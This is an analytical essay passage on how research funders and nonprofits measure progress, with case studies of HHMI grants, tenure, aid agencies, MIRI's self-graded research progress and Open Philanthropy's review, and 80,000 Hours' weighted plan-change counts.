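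Indonesia provides a clearer example of people choosing the easiest output that counts. From 2012, government guidelines encouraged academics to publish in internationally indexed sources but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which usually pass through review faster. Purnell found that conference papers then grew to a share of Indonesian output far above world norms and unlike that of any other country in South-East Asia. More of the conferences also took place in Indonesia. He found the increase in several databases, so it is unlikely that it came from one database indexing more conferences. He did not ask the academics for their reasons, so the link to the guidelines is inferred from the timing and the contrast with neighbouring countries.

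A safety group could not copy a rule against conference papers, because in computer science a conference paper can be harder to publish than a journal article. Somebody who knows the field has to write any list of outlets that count more.

Even a measure that tracks quality can rise without any more good research being done. Pietro Vassallo and co-authors examined the Research Excellence Framework of 2014, in which panels rated British university departments and the ratings determined core funding. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases that resembles the affected one before the change. They found no significant effect on research per author, and some sign that excellent research had become more concentrated in elite universities. A university can improve its rating by hiring someone who would have written the same papers elsewhere. Similarly, a nonprofit can increase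 its reported impact by recruiting a well-known researcher and counting papers that person would have written anyway.

### Long grants at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, and he would have lost his funding if he had not obtained strong data before the grant ended. In 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work.

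Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether a funder's terms can make such gambles more common. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a defined project and stopped if the agency did not renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, funded people rather than projects. It appointed most of them for five years, let them change direction freely and funded them for two more years if it ended the appointment. At renewal, it asked for only their five most notable papers, although they had typically published about 25.

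The institute also tolerated a poor start. About 16 per cent of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28 per cent of the rest lost theirs at the second. Publications predicted who kept their appointment at the second review but not at the first. These terms closely match the exploration contract in Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment.

Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended mainly on NIH grants. They dropped people in either group who had no plausible counterpart in the other, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the investigators, then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. The confidence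 intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Papers per year | Estimated effect of appointment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | 13% to 73% |
| Among the most cited 25% | +31% | 5% to 63% |
| Among the most cited 5% | +55% | 13% to 113% |
| Among the most cited 1% | +97% | 23% to 215% |

The investigators produced more papers of every kind. The increase looks largest for the most influential papers, but the intervals overlap so much that this pattern is only suggestive. The estimate for the top 1 per cent also depends on the method, as a simpler before-and-after comparison gives 44 per cent.

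Azoulay and colleagues measured failure by counting "flops", papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The investigators had 31 to 37 per cent more flops than the comparison group, which Azoulay and colleagues take as evidence of riskier work. But by the same methods, the investigators also published about 25 per cent more papers, so the chance that any one paper flopped had barely risen. The count also misses projects that failed so completely that nobody wrote them up, which is where most of the extra failures might be.

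The papers' subjects are better evidence of exploration. Azoulay and colleagues compared the standard keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. After the investigators were appointed, their keywords overlapped with those of their earlier work about 10 per cent less than the comparison group's did. A wider range of journals also cited their work.

The most useful finding for a funder may be the timing. The two groups' output stayed close for three years after the appointments, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who reviewed the programme at the end of a normal NIH grant would have concluded that it made no difference.

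The study's main weakness is that the institute chose its investigators for their promise. Before their appointments, the investigators already averaged 8.5 papers in the most cited 1 per cent, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Weighting can correct for differences in visible record, but not for a committee's ability to spot people who were about to try something new. The investigators also received more money and did not publish more papers per dollar. Leading scientists gave them detailed criticism, which could have improved the work regardless of the length of the grant. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole package of grant terms than for any single term.

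### How long novel papers wait for citations

All these studies judge research partly by citations, which arrive late for some kinds of work. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured this delay for novel research. They looked at which journals each research article published in 2001 cited, using Web of Science, a large citation database. They counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel if the two journals had little in common. About one article in nine cited at least one new pair.

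For the first three years, highly novel papers were no more likely than ordinary papers in their field to be among the most cited 1 per cent, but after 15 years they were almost 60 per cent more likely. Their citation counts also varied more, so novelty raised the risk of few citations as well as the chance of a great many. Much of the extra citation came from other fields, and the papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. A committee that judged them by early citations or the journal's standing would have undervalued them.

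The study compares each paper with every other paper in the same field and year, and it covers a very large number of papers. Its definition of novelty is weaker. An unusual pair of journals can indicate a new combination of ideas, but it can also come from carelessly chosen references, and a highly original paper can cite only the usual journals. The study also can't show that novelty caused the later citations. Even so, it gives a reason to distrust any citation count taken within three years of publication, including those in the Australian dispute.

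Citations are hard to use as an incentive. Schneider points out that they reflect research done years before the money arrives, so a university can do little to raise them by changing what it does now. They are harder to manipulate than paper counts but give less guidance.

### Before and after tenure

American academics usually spend several years on probation before their university decides whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. Publications weigh heavily in the decision. Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues (2025), in *Tenure and research trajectories*, combined seven sources of data on more than 12,000 academics in 15 disciplines to compare their research before and after the decision.

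The number of papers academics published typically rose steeply during probation and peaked just before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology. After tenure, academics produced more novel work but fewer highly cited papers. These changes followed the year of tenure rather than age, since academics who received tenure later in their careers also changed direction later.

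A fixed review date may encourage people to finish publishable work before it and postpone their riskier ideas until afterwards. The differences between fields suggest that funding also matters. The head of a laboratory must keep winning grants to support students and staff, so tenure removes less of the pressure than it does for a mathematician.

The fall in highly cited papers contrasts with the Howard Hughes results. The delay that Wang and colleagues found could explain part of the fall, since more novel work would take longer to gain recognition. The incentives also differ, because Howard Hughes investigators faced a lenient review and then a demanding one, whereas tenure brings security without a similar test later. Security may lead people to explore without helping them explore well, as happened with the lemonade sellers on a fixed wage. However, tenure is not randomly assigned, and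 academics take on other duties at about the same time, such as running departments, that could reduce the quality of their research.

### Aid projects that are hard to check

Academic research at least produces papers to count. Much of an aid agency's work, such as helping a ministry manage its budget, is closer to that of a safety nonprofit because outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has succeeded.

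Dan Honig (2018), in *Navigation by Judgment*, studied how aid agencies control their field staff. Some agencies give staff targets to report against and little freedom to change a project. Others let staff rely on what they learn locally. Honig gathered ratings of more than 14,000 projects from nine agencies and compared how each agency's results changed as conditions in the recipient country became less predictable. Because he compared each agency with itself, an agency whose evaluators were generous everywhere would not distort the result.

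Projects tended to do worse in unpredictable places, especially when the agency gave its staff less freedom. Tight control did little harm where outsiders could verify the result, as with a road, and more harm where they could not, as with advice to a government. Honig's explanation is that a target fixes in advance what counts as progress. If conditions change, field staff who can see that the target no longer makes sense have to choose between meeting it and doing something useful.

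This pattern largely matches what Ouchi's scheme predicts, and it rests on far more data than Ouchi had. But the data cover only nine agencies, which differ in more than their reporting rules. For example, an agency that trusts its staff may also attract better staff. The ratings come from the agencies' evaluation systems, so they are expert judgements of work that is hard to observe. Honig supplemented the ratings with paired case studies of American and British aid projects, which make his explanation more credible but don't rule out the alternatives.

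His results do not favour freedom everywhere. For a task that is predictable and easy to verify, targets cost little and may help.

### From national systems to a group of five or fifty

A small nonprofit can face a stronger incentive to publish than an Australian university did. Suppose a funder made clear that the imaginary interpretability group would keep its $1.5 million grant only if it published four papers a year. Each paper would then be worth $375,000 to the group, several hundred times what a paper earned a university in 1996. Even without a government formula, the group would have the same reason to write easy papers, and fewer other incentives to offset it.

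The shift between journal quartiles applies less well here because it depends on a ranked set of journals, and much AI safety research appears at conferences or directly online. A small group also could not detect the shift in its own record. If the share of its papers in weak outlets rose from 25 to 40 per cent, it would need about 150 papers from before the change and 150 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing. At four papers a year, that would take 76 years, so a director would do better to read the papers.

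The cost of reporting applies to a small research organisation much as it does to a university. The University of Central Queensland told the Australian government that it spent more on collecting and verifying its publication data than it received for the publications. Most universities still wanted to keep the publication count. When the government proposed dropping it in 1999, more than half were earning an above-average share of their formula funding from it, and their association successfully defended it. A nonprofit that does well on a funder's metric has a similar reason not to point out the metric's faults.

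The five-paper limit is the easiest of the Howard Hughes terms to copy. A nonprofit can adopt it without anyone's permission by submitting its two or three best pieces of work each year without reporting how many it produced, which removes the reward for an extra mediocre paper. Only the funder can offer longer grants or two years of funding after refusing a renewal.

The Howard Hughes results may not apply to a new group. The institute selected scientists with outstanding records, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the effects may not hold for less accomplished people or in a much larger programme. Junior researchers who have never run a project may need earlier correction. Five years is also a long wait for a safety group that expects much more capable AI systems before then.

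Honig's findings depend on distance between the people who set targets and those who see the work. Five people in one office have almost no such distance, so they can revise a target informally a couple of months after setting it. A group of 50 with team leaders and quarterly reports has some. At either size, the distance is greatest between the group and its funder, and a grant agreement that fixes two years of deliverables in advance can put researchers in the same position as Honig's field staff.

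## MIRI's ratings of its own progress, and an outside review of the same work

A research group and its funder can judge the same work very differently. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy both assessed MIRI's research and published their reasons.

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years mainly explaining the risks of AI. It changed its name in 2013 and turned to technical research, most of it on a highly theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations. The aim was to work out how an AI system should reason and make decisions in principle, even with enormous computing power. MIRI's leaders doubted that anybody could make a very capable system safe without understanding this first. The results were mostly definitions and theorems, so no benchmark could measure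 progress.

### From counting papers to rating progress

MIRI's review of 2014 relied mostly on counts. It listed 14 technical papers and reports, 15 strategic analyses, 54 interviews with experts and about 85 people who attended workshops run by local study groups. The footnotes show how rough such counts are. One of the 14 reports was a series of blog posts, and seven of the ten from the year before were unusually short write-ups that followed a single workshop. MIRI also decided halfway through the year to do fewer interviews because the returns seemed to be diminishing.

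In 2015, two donors asked how a non-specialist could tell whether MIRI was the right group to work on the problem. In *Assessing our past and potential impact*, MIRI advised anyone who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait for academics to respond. It pointed to seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014, but called progress on its chosen problems a more direct measure of success. Large-scale progress would mean taking a problem that nobody could solve even in principle and finding a solution that lacked only a practical algorithm.

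That test is fairly clear, but MIRI's yearly reviews used a looser one. For 2015, Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, compared expected and actual progress in each of five research areas, using words that ranged from "limited" to "sizable". MIRI did the same for 2016.

| Research area | Question | 2015: predicted → actual | 2016: predicted → actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | How to reason about mathematical facts that take too long to work out, and about a world that contains the reasoner | Modest → sizable | Sizable → sizable |
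| Decision theory | How to choose when others can predict the choice | Modest → modest | Modest → modest |
| Vingean reflection | How to trust a system more capable than oneself | Modest → modest | Limited → modest-to-strong |
| Error tolerance | How to keep a flawed system correctable | Modest → limited | Modest → limited |
| Value specification | How to give a system the goals its designers intend | Limited → limited | Modest → weak-to-modest |

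Progress matched the prediction in five of the ten cases, exceeded it in two and fell short in three. MIRI gave itself the lowest grade for error tolerance two years running, which an organisation that only wanted to impress donors would be unlikely to do. The grade also seems to have reflected real difficulty in the area. By the end of 2017, MIRI had found it harder to make progress on the machine learning agenda that was meant to advance error tolerance than on its other work, and the researchers on that agenda had moved to other projects.

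The explanations beside the grades are more useful than the grades, as they were in Wikimedia's report. Bourgon wrote that the poor result in 2015 might mean that the problem was harder than MIRI had thought, or that it had to wait for advances in logical uncertainty. For 2016 MIRI partly blamed the time its researchers had spent writing up results and proposals. Its executive director, Nate Soares, considered this one of the year's main mistakes.

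### Who predicted what, and when

A prediction is a fair test only if the forecaster commits to it before knowing the result. The 2015 expectations appear in the review of 2015, next to the results. Soares made his 2016 predictions early that year but kept them private until August. In the August post that published them, MIRI also promised "a sizable new logical uncertainty result" once the researchers had finished writing it up. So the result already existed when readers first saw the prediction of sizable progress, and they had to trust Soares that he had made the prediction earlier. He published his predictions for 2017 early that year.

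Soares also judged the results. He set MIRI's strategy and raised money for it, so he had reasons to see progress, but he understood the research far better than a donor could. In 2018 he handed the predictions to Scott Garrabrant, who was responsible for the most important result in the table.

The words on the rating scale are harder to defend. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* numbered them from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable" and explained that a grade depended on the largest result in an area. One modest result and ten modest results would both earn a 3. This sensibly avoids rewarding many small papers. But MIRI gave no examples of a modest result, so another judge could not have repeated the grading. The scale also had no zero, so a year in which an approach turned out to be a dead end would still have counted as limited progress.

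The predictions also combined the size of a possible result with its likelihood. Soares gave logical uncertainty a 2 for 2017, meaning that small progress was most likely and a large insight was possible but unlikely. If the large insight had come, nobody could have said whether the prediction was wrong.

A simple comparison suggests that the predictions added little. Soares's five predictions for 2016 were off by a total of six steps on the scale, while repeating the 2015 grades would have given an error of two. In 2017 his predictions were off by four steps and the repeated grades by five. Ten cases are too few to judge a forecaster, and half of his error for 2016 came from underestimating progress in Vingean reflection, where new work on logical uncertainty unexpectedly solved several old problems.

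The record also became less reliable as MIRI reorganised it. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) merged most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification into one category. Progress in the merged category in 2016 was rated 4 against a prediction of 3, which looks like a near miss. In the original categories, all three predictions had been wrong, one too low and two too high. MIRI pointed this out itself and printed the old categories as well. It did not correct a later mistake in *2017 in review* (2018), which lists the 2016 prediction for logical uncertainty as 3, although every earlier page gives it as 5. The mistake makes it look as if MIRI beat a prediction that it only met.

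### Eight outside reviewers and 100 hours of reading

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund MIRI's expansion and found MIRI's work especially difficult to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five notable papers or results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the internal reviews. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote external reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

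The outside reviewers never saw the fifth result, a method called logical induction. MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, from a presentation. MIRI came to regard logical induction as possibly its most significant technical result.

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict them. His answers are in an appendix to his reply, Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*.

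| Work | Soares's odds of a good, middling or bad outside review | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs | 10%, 65%, 25% | Impressive, and few people could have done it |
| Probabilities that respect logical relationships | 20%, 60%, 20% | One found it uninteresting, the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 8%, 57%, 35% | Fairly easy to derive, with proofs that needed more rigour |
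| A theory of approximate prediction (unfinished draft) | 25%, 35%, 40% | Very mixed |

The review form asked how hard it would be for someone else to produce similar results. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes two very different answers for the paper on observed patterns. One reviewer thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could replicate the results in a couple of weeks, and would need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". They agreed that the paper was not a major achievement, but their time estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

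Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. It summed up the advisers' discussion by comparing the reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison came from an impression formed in conversation, and it covered five selected items that favoured newer staff, not all of MIRI's work. It therefore doesn't establish that MIRI was very poor value, even though MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone.

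Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the whole agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The most capable AI systems built since then have relied on deep learning, so this doubt has held up better than many forecasts from 2016. A reviewer who checked only whether the theorems were correct and difficult would not have raised this doubt.

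### Why the two verdicts differed

The reviewers' ranking was almost the reverse of MIRI's. They were most impressed by the theorem prover, which was part of MIRI's work on Vingean reflection, an area where MIRI had rated its 2015 progress as modest. They were least impressed by the work on logical uncertainty, where MIRI had claimed sizable progress.

The main reason is that the reviewers judged one paper at a time. For example, a reasoner might have to assign probabilities to digits of π that nobody has computed. The probabilities should respect logic, so the chances that a particular digit is a 3 and that it is a 7 cannot add up to more than 1. They should also respect observed patterns, so after seeing many digits the reasoner should expect each one about equally often. One paper met the first requirement and another met the second, but the two methods seemed incompatible. Soares agreed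 with the reviewers that neither paper was very compelling on its own. MIRI was interested because it had split the problem in two and found that the halves did not fit together. Logical induction then met both requirements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had objected in advance to treating difficulty as a sign of value. He expected that the ideas that eventually help make AI safe would have simple cores, and that reviewers who had not spent years on the problem would think they could have found them themselves. That is plausible for basic research, where asking the right question can take most of the effort. But people could use the same argument to defend research that is simple because it is trivial.

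MIRI's more general defence, which it gave Open Philanthropy before the review, was that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unfavourable review is weak evidence against progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder starts with a 50 per cent chance that the progress is real, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if it is and 95 per cent of the time if it isn't. After an unfavourable review, the funder should still put the chance of real progress at 46 per cent.

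But this defence weakens the advice MIRI had given donors a year earlier, which was to wait for the academic community's judgement. If academics would be unimpressed either way, waiting for them would not have helped donors much. Open Philanthropy took the warning seriously but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, apart from the conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

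Both sides made errors in the detailed exchange. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on observed patterns incorrect. One reviewer found several gaps in its proofs and said they left it unclear whether the results were valid, though the gaps could probably be fixed. MIRI issued clarifications and updated the paper. The same reviewer complained that the paper ignored the simplest standard algorithm, and Soares replied that one section included an example constructed specifically to show that this algorithm fails. He wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all of" another reviewer's largely negative assessment of the paper.

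The choice of papers also mattered. Soares had counted the two probability papers as one result, and his list of five included a game theory paper that the review did not cover. He gave that paper at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review, a higher chance than he gave any paper the reviewers read.

### A grant despite the review, then a larger one

Open Philanthropy recommended giving MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its own assessment, partly because few people were clearly qualified to make one. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with two things that neither the review forms nor MIRI's five grades measured: describing the problem of aligning AI with human values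 in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else was, and inspiring or assisting other researchers.

Open Philanthropy made its next decision sooner than planned, recommending $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, two and a half times as much per year as before. By then MIRI had published its paper on logical induction, and a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed it very favourably. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI too strongly, because it had since made more grants in the field.

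Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. One expert's enthusiasm is poor evidence about what the average expert thinks, but it is better evidence about a small chance of a large success. A funder that expects a few results to account for most of the value should care about that chance. Soares regretted the time spent on write-ups, but outsiders could not review logical induction properly until MIRI had written it up.

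### Research that outsiders could not read

By then MIRI had begun to publish less. In 2017 it started new lines of research that it planned to keep private at least until late that year. It feared that some results could speed up the development of dangerous AI, and it didn't want researchers to have to weigh that risk for every result. In November 2018 MIRI explained its decision to keep new results private by default.

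The yearly grades then covered a shrinking part of MIRI's work. For 2017, MIRI graded only its public research, leaving out anything it did not expect to publish soon. A low grade could mean that the researchers had struggled or that they had spent their time on something secret. Donors could still check inputs such as hiring. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) gave a target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019.

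Even the public work remained hard to judge. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, an outside comparison of charities, found that assessing the work required considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision. The comparison also argued that few people elsewhere, even among those worried about AI, would have produced the same research. This counts in MIRI's favour, because the research might not have been done otherwise, but it doesn't show that the research was useful.

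Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.65 million for MIRI over two years, based on a committee's decision, and $7.7 million for 2020. MIRI's yearly spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to just over $7.4 million in 2020.

MIRI itself gave the harshest assessment of its private research. In December 2019 it reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Open Philanthropy had reviewed different work in 2016, so this failure doesn't prove its reviewers right.

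Soares said part of the reason was that the research was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought very capable AI might arrive and how hard he thought the alignment problem was. The 1–5 scale could not have shown this, because it measured only the largest result of each year, and a group could give itself a 5 every year and still make too little progress in the time left.

MIRI scaled back its alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy, and later turned to policy and public communication. According to *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update*, the organisation had a team working on technical questions of AI governance, a forthcoming book, and plans to hire more communications specialists in 2025. In 2025 it held its first formal fundraiser in several years. Its website now carries the banner "Do Not Accept the creation of superintelligence".

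MIRI shifted from theoretical research to policy and outreach, although Merton would have expected an organisation to become attached to research it had done for so many years. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could do the new work, which may require quite different skills.

### What each judgement caught and missed

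MIRI's own researchers could better see where a line of work was leading. They recognised the importance of splitting the problem of logical uncertainty before the final result existed, and they abandoned the later project without an outsider telling them to. But Soares graded progress on problems that he and his colleagues had already decided were important, so they could have earned high grades while working on the wrong problems. The scheme also did not require anyone to check a proof.

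The outside review did better on both counts. The reviewers found the gaps in the proofs and questioned whether the agenda would apply to the kind of AI that companies were likely to build. The review's weakness was that they read separate papers without the ideas that connected them, and most of them never saw the best result.

The imaginary interpretability nonprofit could reduce both problems with little effort. In January, its researchers could write down what would count as a modest or a sizable result, with an example of each, and send the page to someone outside the group. When they ask for a review, they could submit their papers with a short account of how they fit together, and ask separately whether the work is sound and whether it would matter if it succeeded.

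## What other nonprofits counted, from 80,000 Hours to METR

MIRI graded its progress in words, one research area at a time. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, tried to express most of its impact as a single number. It published the formula, the yearly totals and a long list of its own mistakes, so its attempt is unusually easy to follow.

80,000 Hours (2025) describes its work as helping talented people into careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems, and it now concentrates on jobs that help the world cope with very capable AI. Although it is not a research laboratory, it has much the same measurement problem as a safety research group. The benefit comes years after the advice, several organisations help the same people, and a few cases probably account for most of the value. If anything, 80,000 Hours can measure its progress more easily, because it can survey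 thousands of users about what they did, while a team of five researchers finishes only a handful of projects a year.

### How to count a changed career

80,000 Hours' basic unit was the *significant plan change*. At first, someone counted if their confidence in a career path, cause or next step had shifted by at least 20 per cent and there was a plausible story about how 80,000 Hours had caused the shift. Staff found this hard to measure, so in 2015 they adopted a simpler rule, set out in *New definition of a significant plan change*. Someone now counted if they told the charity that it had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Switching from academia to politics counted, as did giving away an extra 10 per cent of income, but considering a new career and rejecting it did not.

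The new rule made counting easier. Staff could add up survey answers every month, and would estimate how much better the new careers were, and whether people would have changed anyway, only once every year or two. The monthly number therefore measured what people believed about their own impact.

The easiest way to raise a plain count of plan changes is to cause many small ones. To prevent this, 80,000 Hours staff began in October 2015 to give each change 0.1, 1 or 10 points, based on how much impact they expected it to add beyond what would have happened without them. They called the sum "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". *Update on number of significant plan changes* (80,000 Hours, 2016) gives typical cases.

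| Points | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 10 | Someone goes to work at a highly effective organisation, or starts giving such organisations more than $100,000 a year, largely because of 80,000 Hours |
| 1 | Someone pledges to give away 10 per cent of their income, or starts graduate study to prepare for work on a pressing problem |
| 0.1 | Someone moves into a job that builds useful skills, with a less obvious focus on pressing problems |

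In 2015 the unweighted count grew by 377 per cent, while the weighted total grew by 120 per cent.

### A target that contradicted the strategy

At the end of 2015 the charity set a target of tripling its monthly points within a year, and it reached that target in November 2016, at about 150 points a month. 80,000 Hours (2016) then announced that it would triple the rate again in 2017, to 450 a month, though it expected this to be hard.

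80,000 Hours had also decided to concentrate on the largest changes. In 2016 the number of 1-point changes had more than quadrupled, while 10-point changes had risen only from 11 to 19. This decision conflicted with the target, because the quickest way to hit it was to produce more small changes. By the figures in the charity's *Annual review December 2017* (2017), 1-point changes made up 71 per cent of the 922 points recorded in 2016, and 10-point changes made up 21 per cent. To triple the year's total through 10-point changes alone, the charity would have needed about 203 of them, and each took an average of about two years from the day someone joined the newsletter.

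80,000 Hours dropped the tripling target in June 2017, admitting it would have missed it. It aimed instead for 40 ten-point changes that year and recorded 50. *Our mistakes* lists the original target among the charity's errors of 2017, because more thought about plans and metrics would have exposed the problem earlier and made the charity more effective for several months.

The points did improve one decision. In December 2016 the charity called hiring ten people to give its career workshop full-time "a solid path to scale up". Two months later it stopped the workshops, after finding that one-on-one coaching of carefully chosen people produced more points per hour and many more 10-point changes. Staff were comparing two of their own programmes over the same period, so most errors in the scale would have affected both.

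Comparisons between years were less reliable, because the total depended on how hard staff looked. Staff credited each change to the month in which they heard about it. Two of the best months of 2017, with 11 and 13 ten-point changes, were partly the result of an extra effort to assess impact. According to an appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours removed several survey appeals from its website that year, and the number of people who filled in a survey fell from 6,680 to 3,909. The number of 1-point changes fell by 145, mainly, staff thought, because they put less effort into tracking them.

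### One person with two-fifths of the points

By the end of 2017, staff believed that some 10-point changes were worth about 100 times as much as a 1-point change, so they added categories of 100 and 1,000 points. A typical 100-point change was someone taking a promising position in a field that the charity prioritised, such as AI strategy research at OpenAI. For the same careers, the 2017 total was twice that of 2016 under the new categories and 31 per cent higher under the old ones.

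The new categories probably reflected the value of the careers better, but they made the total depend on very few people. In 2018 the charity aimed for 2,200 points and recorded 1,713. 80,000 Hours (2019) said the clearest reason for the fall from 2017 was that it had not recorded another 1,000-point change. One person had supplied about two-fifths of the 2017 points. Staff had put the chance of finding another such person in 2018 at only 25 to 50 per cent, so much of the result was always likely to depend on luck.

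They had meanwhile revised their view of the weights again, to 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 points. The appendix gives the 2018 results with both sets of weights.

| Result for 2018 | Weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | Weights of 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Points recorded | 1,713 | 2,068 |
| Shortfall against the target | 487 (22%) | 62 (3%) |
| Change from 2017 | −23% | −33% |
| Change from 2017 without the 1,000-point case | +28% | +73% |

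The revised weights make the shortfall against the target look trivial and the fall from 2017 look worse, although both columns cover the same people and careers. For 2019 the charity predicted between 600 and 4,000 points, a range so wide that a manager could learn little from whether the year ended above or below target.

The year's total was also a poor measure of that year's work. Staff estimated that if they had cut the charity to one person who kept the website running and continued tracking, it would still have recorded about 1,100 points in 2018. By that estimate, only about 600 of the 1,713 points depended on everyone else's work that year. Much of their work would show up only in later totals.

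The standard for awarding points drifted too. The number of 10-point changes fell from 50 to 38 in 2018. Staff realised that they had become stricter about what deserved 10 points, rescored several cases, and still thought the reported number was about 20 per cent too low. If they were right, the true number was about 47, and stricter scoring explained most of the decline. The decline could also have come from fewer hours of advice or, more worryingly, from less effective advice, and staff could not tell these causes apart from the scores. They started writing a scoring guide with many examples, a guide that MIRI's scale also lacked.

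In 2018, 80,000 Hours began formally recording negative changes, where it had made someone's career worse or led them to do harm. It listed five cases and added a survey question to find more, though people its advice had put off entirely were unlikely to answer.

### Who gets the credit

Each score was supposed to reflect the charity's counterfactual contribution, but this is difficult to define when several groups help the same person. The appendix gives the example of Sally, who changes her career after 49 hours of help from Group A and one hour from Group B. If she needed both, each group can claim the full value, because she would not have changed her career without it. If help from either group would have been enough, neither can claim anything. 80,000 Hours knew of this flaw and had found no better system.

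A safety group can face the same problem. Suppose an AI company holds back a model after the interpretability nonprofit's detector and another group's monitor both raise an alarm. If the company would have acted only on two alarms, each group can tell its funders that it stopped the release. If one alarm would have been enough, neither group made a counterfactual difference, although together they did.

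Even the simpler question of whether 80,000 Hours had made a difference at all required more careful interviews. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), contacted some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what would have happened without the charity. Some described a significantly smaller role for the charity than the review had reported. Cotra estimated that the charity's impact on the changes tracked in the review was half as large as stated.

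80,000 Hours called this the most important mistake it found in 2019. It concluded that it had been too quick to believe people who said it had changed their careers, especially people with ties to the effective altruism community, which often helps members change careers anyway. By the end of 2018 it had recorded 21 career changes that it scored at 100 points or more. It later decided that five of these did not meet its standard.

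The error was large enough to affect the case for funding 80,000 Hours. Its 2018 review had estimated that a typical 100-point change was worth at least a year of work as effective as its own staff's. Producing one took 0.45 years of staff time and $45,000. If the benefit was half as large, a change might have been worth only half a year of work, little more than the staff time alone. Donors and researchers in the community had given much higher valuations, typically $1 million to $3 million in donations per change. Half of that would still far exceed the cost, but 80,000 Hours had already warned that these valuations could be too high.

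The points had also not been worth the effort. Many donors did not find them helpful, and they often did not help staff set priorities.

### Two replacements and no single number

In 2019 the charity spent about a year of one person's work on two new systems for tracking plan changes. The first, for *criteria-based plan changes*, covers many people and applies fixed rules, so that staff can rate cases quickly and agree more often. The second examines a few *top plan changes* in depth, on the assumption that they account for most of the value. In its review of 2020, 80,000 Hours (2021) reported 188 criteria-based plan changes and a net 11 top plan changes (12 added and one removed because it no longer qualified). Donors could not compare either number with the points from earlier years.

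80,000 Hours could have reported anywhere from 19 to 1,021 successes from its 2022 user survey, depending on the standard it chose. Of those who answered, 1,021 said the charity had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 as criteria-based plan changes because they had taken a different job or course of study and estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that they would not have done so otherwise. From the written answers, staff judged 69 of the cases moderately impressive and 19 the most impressive.

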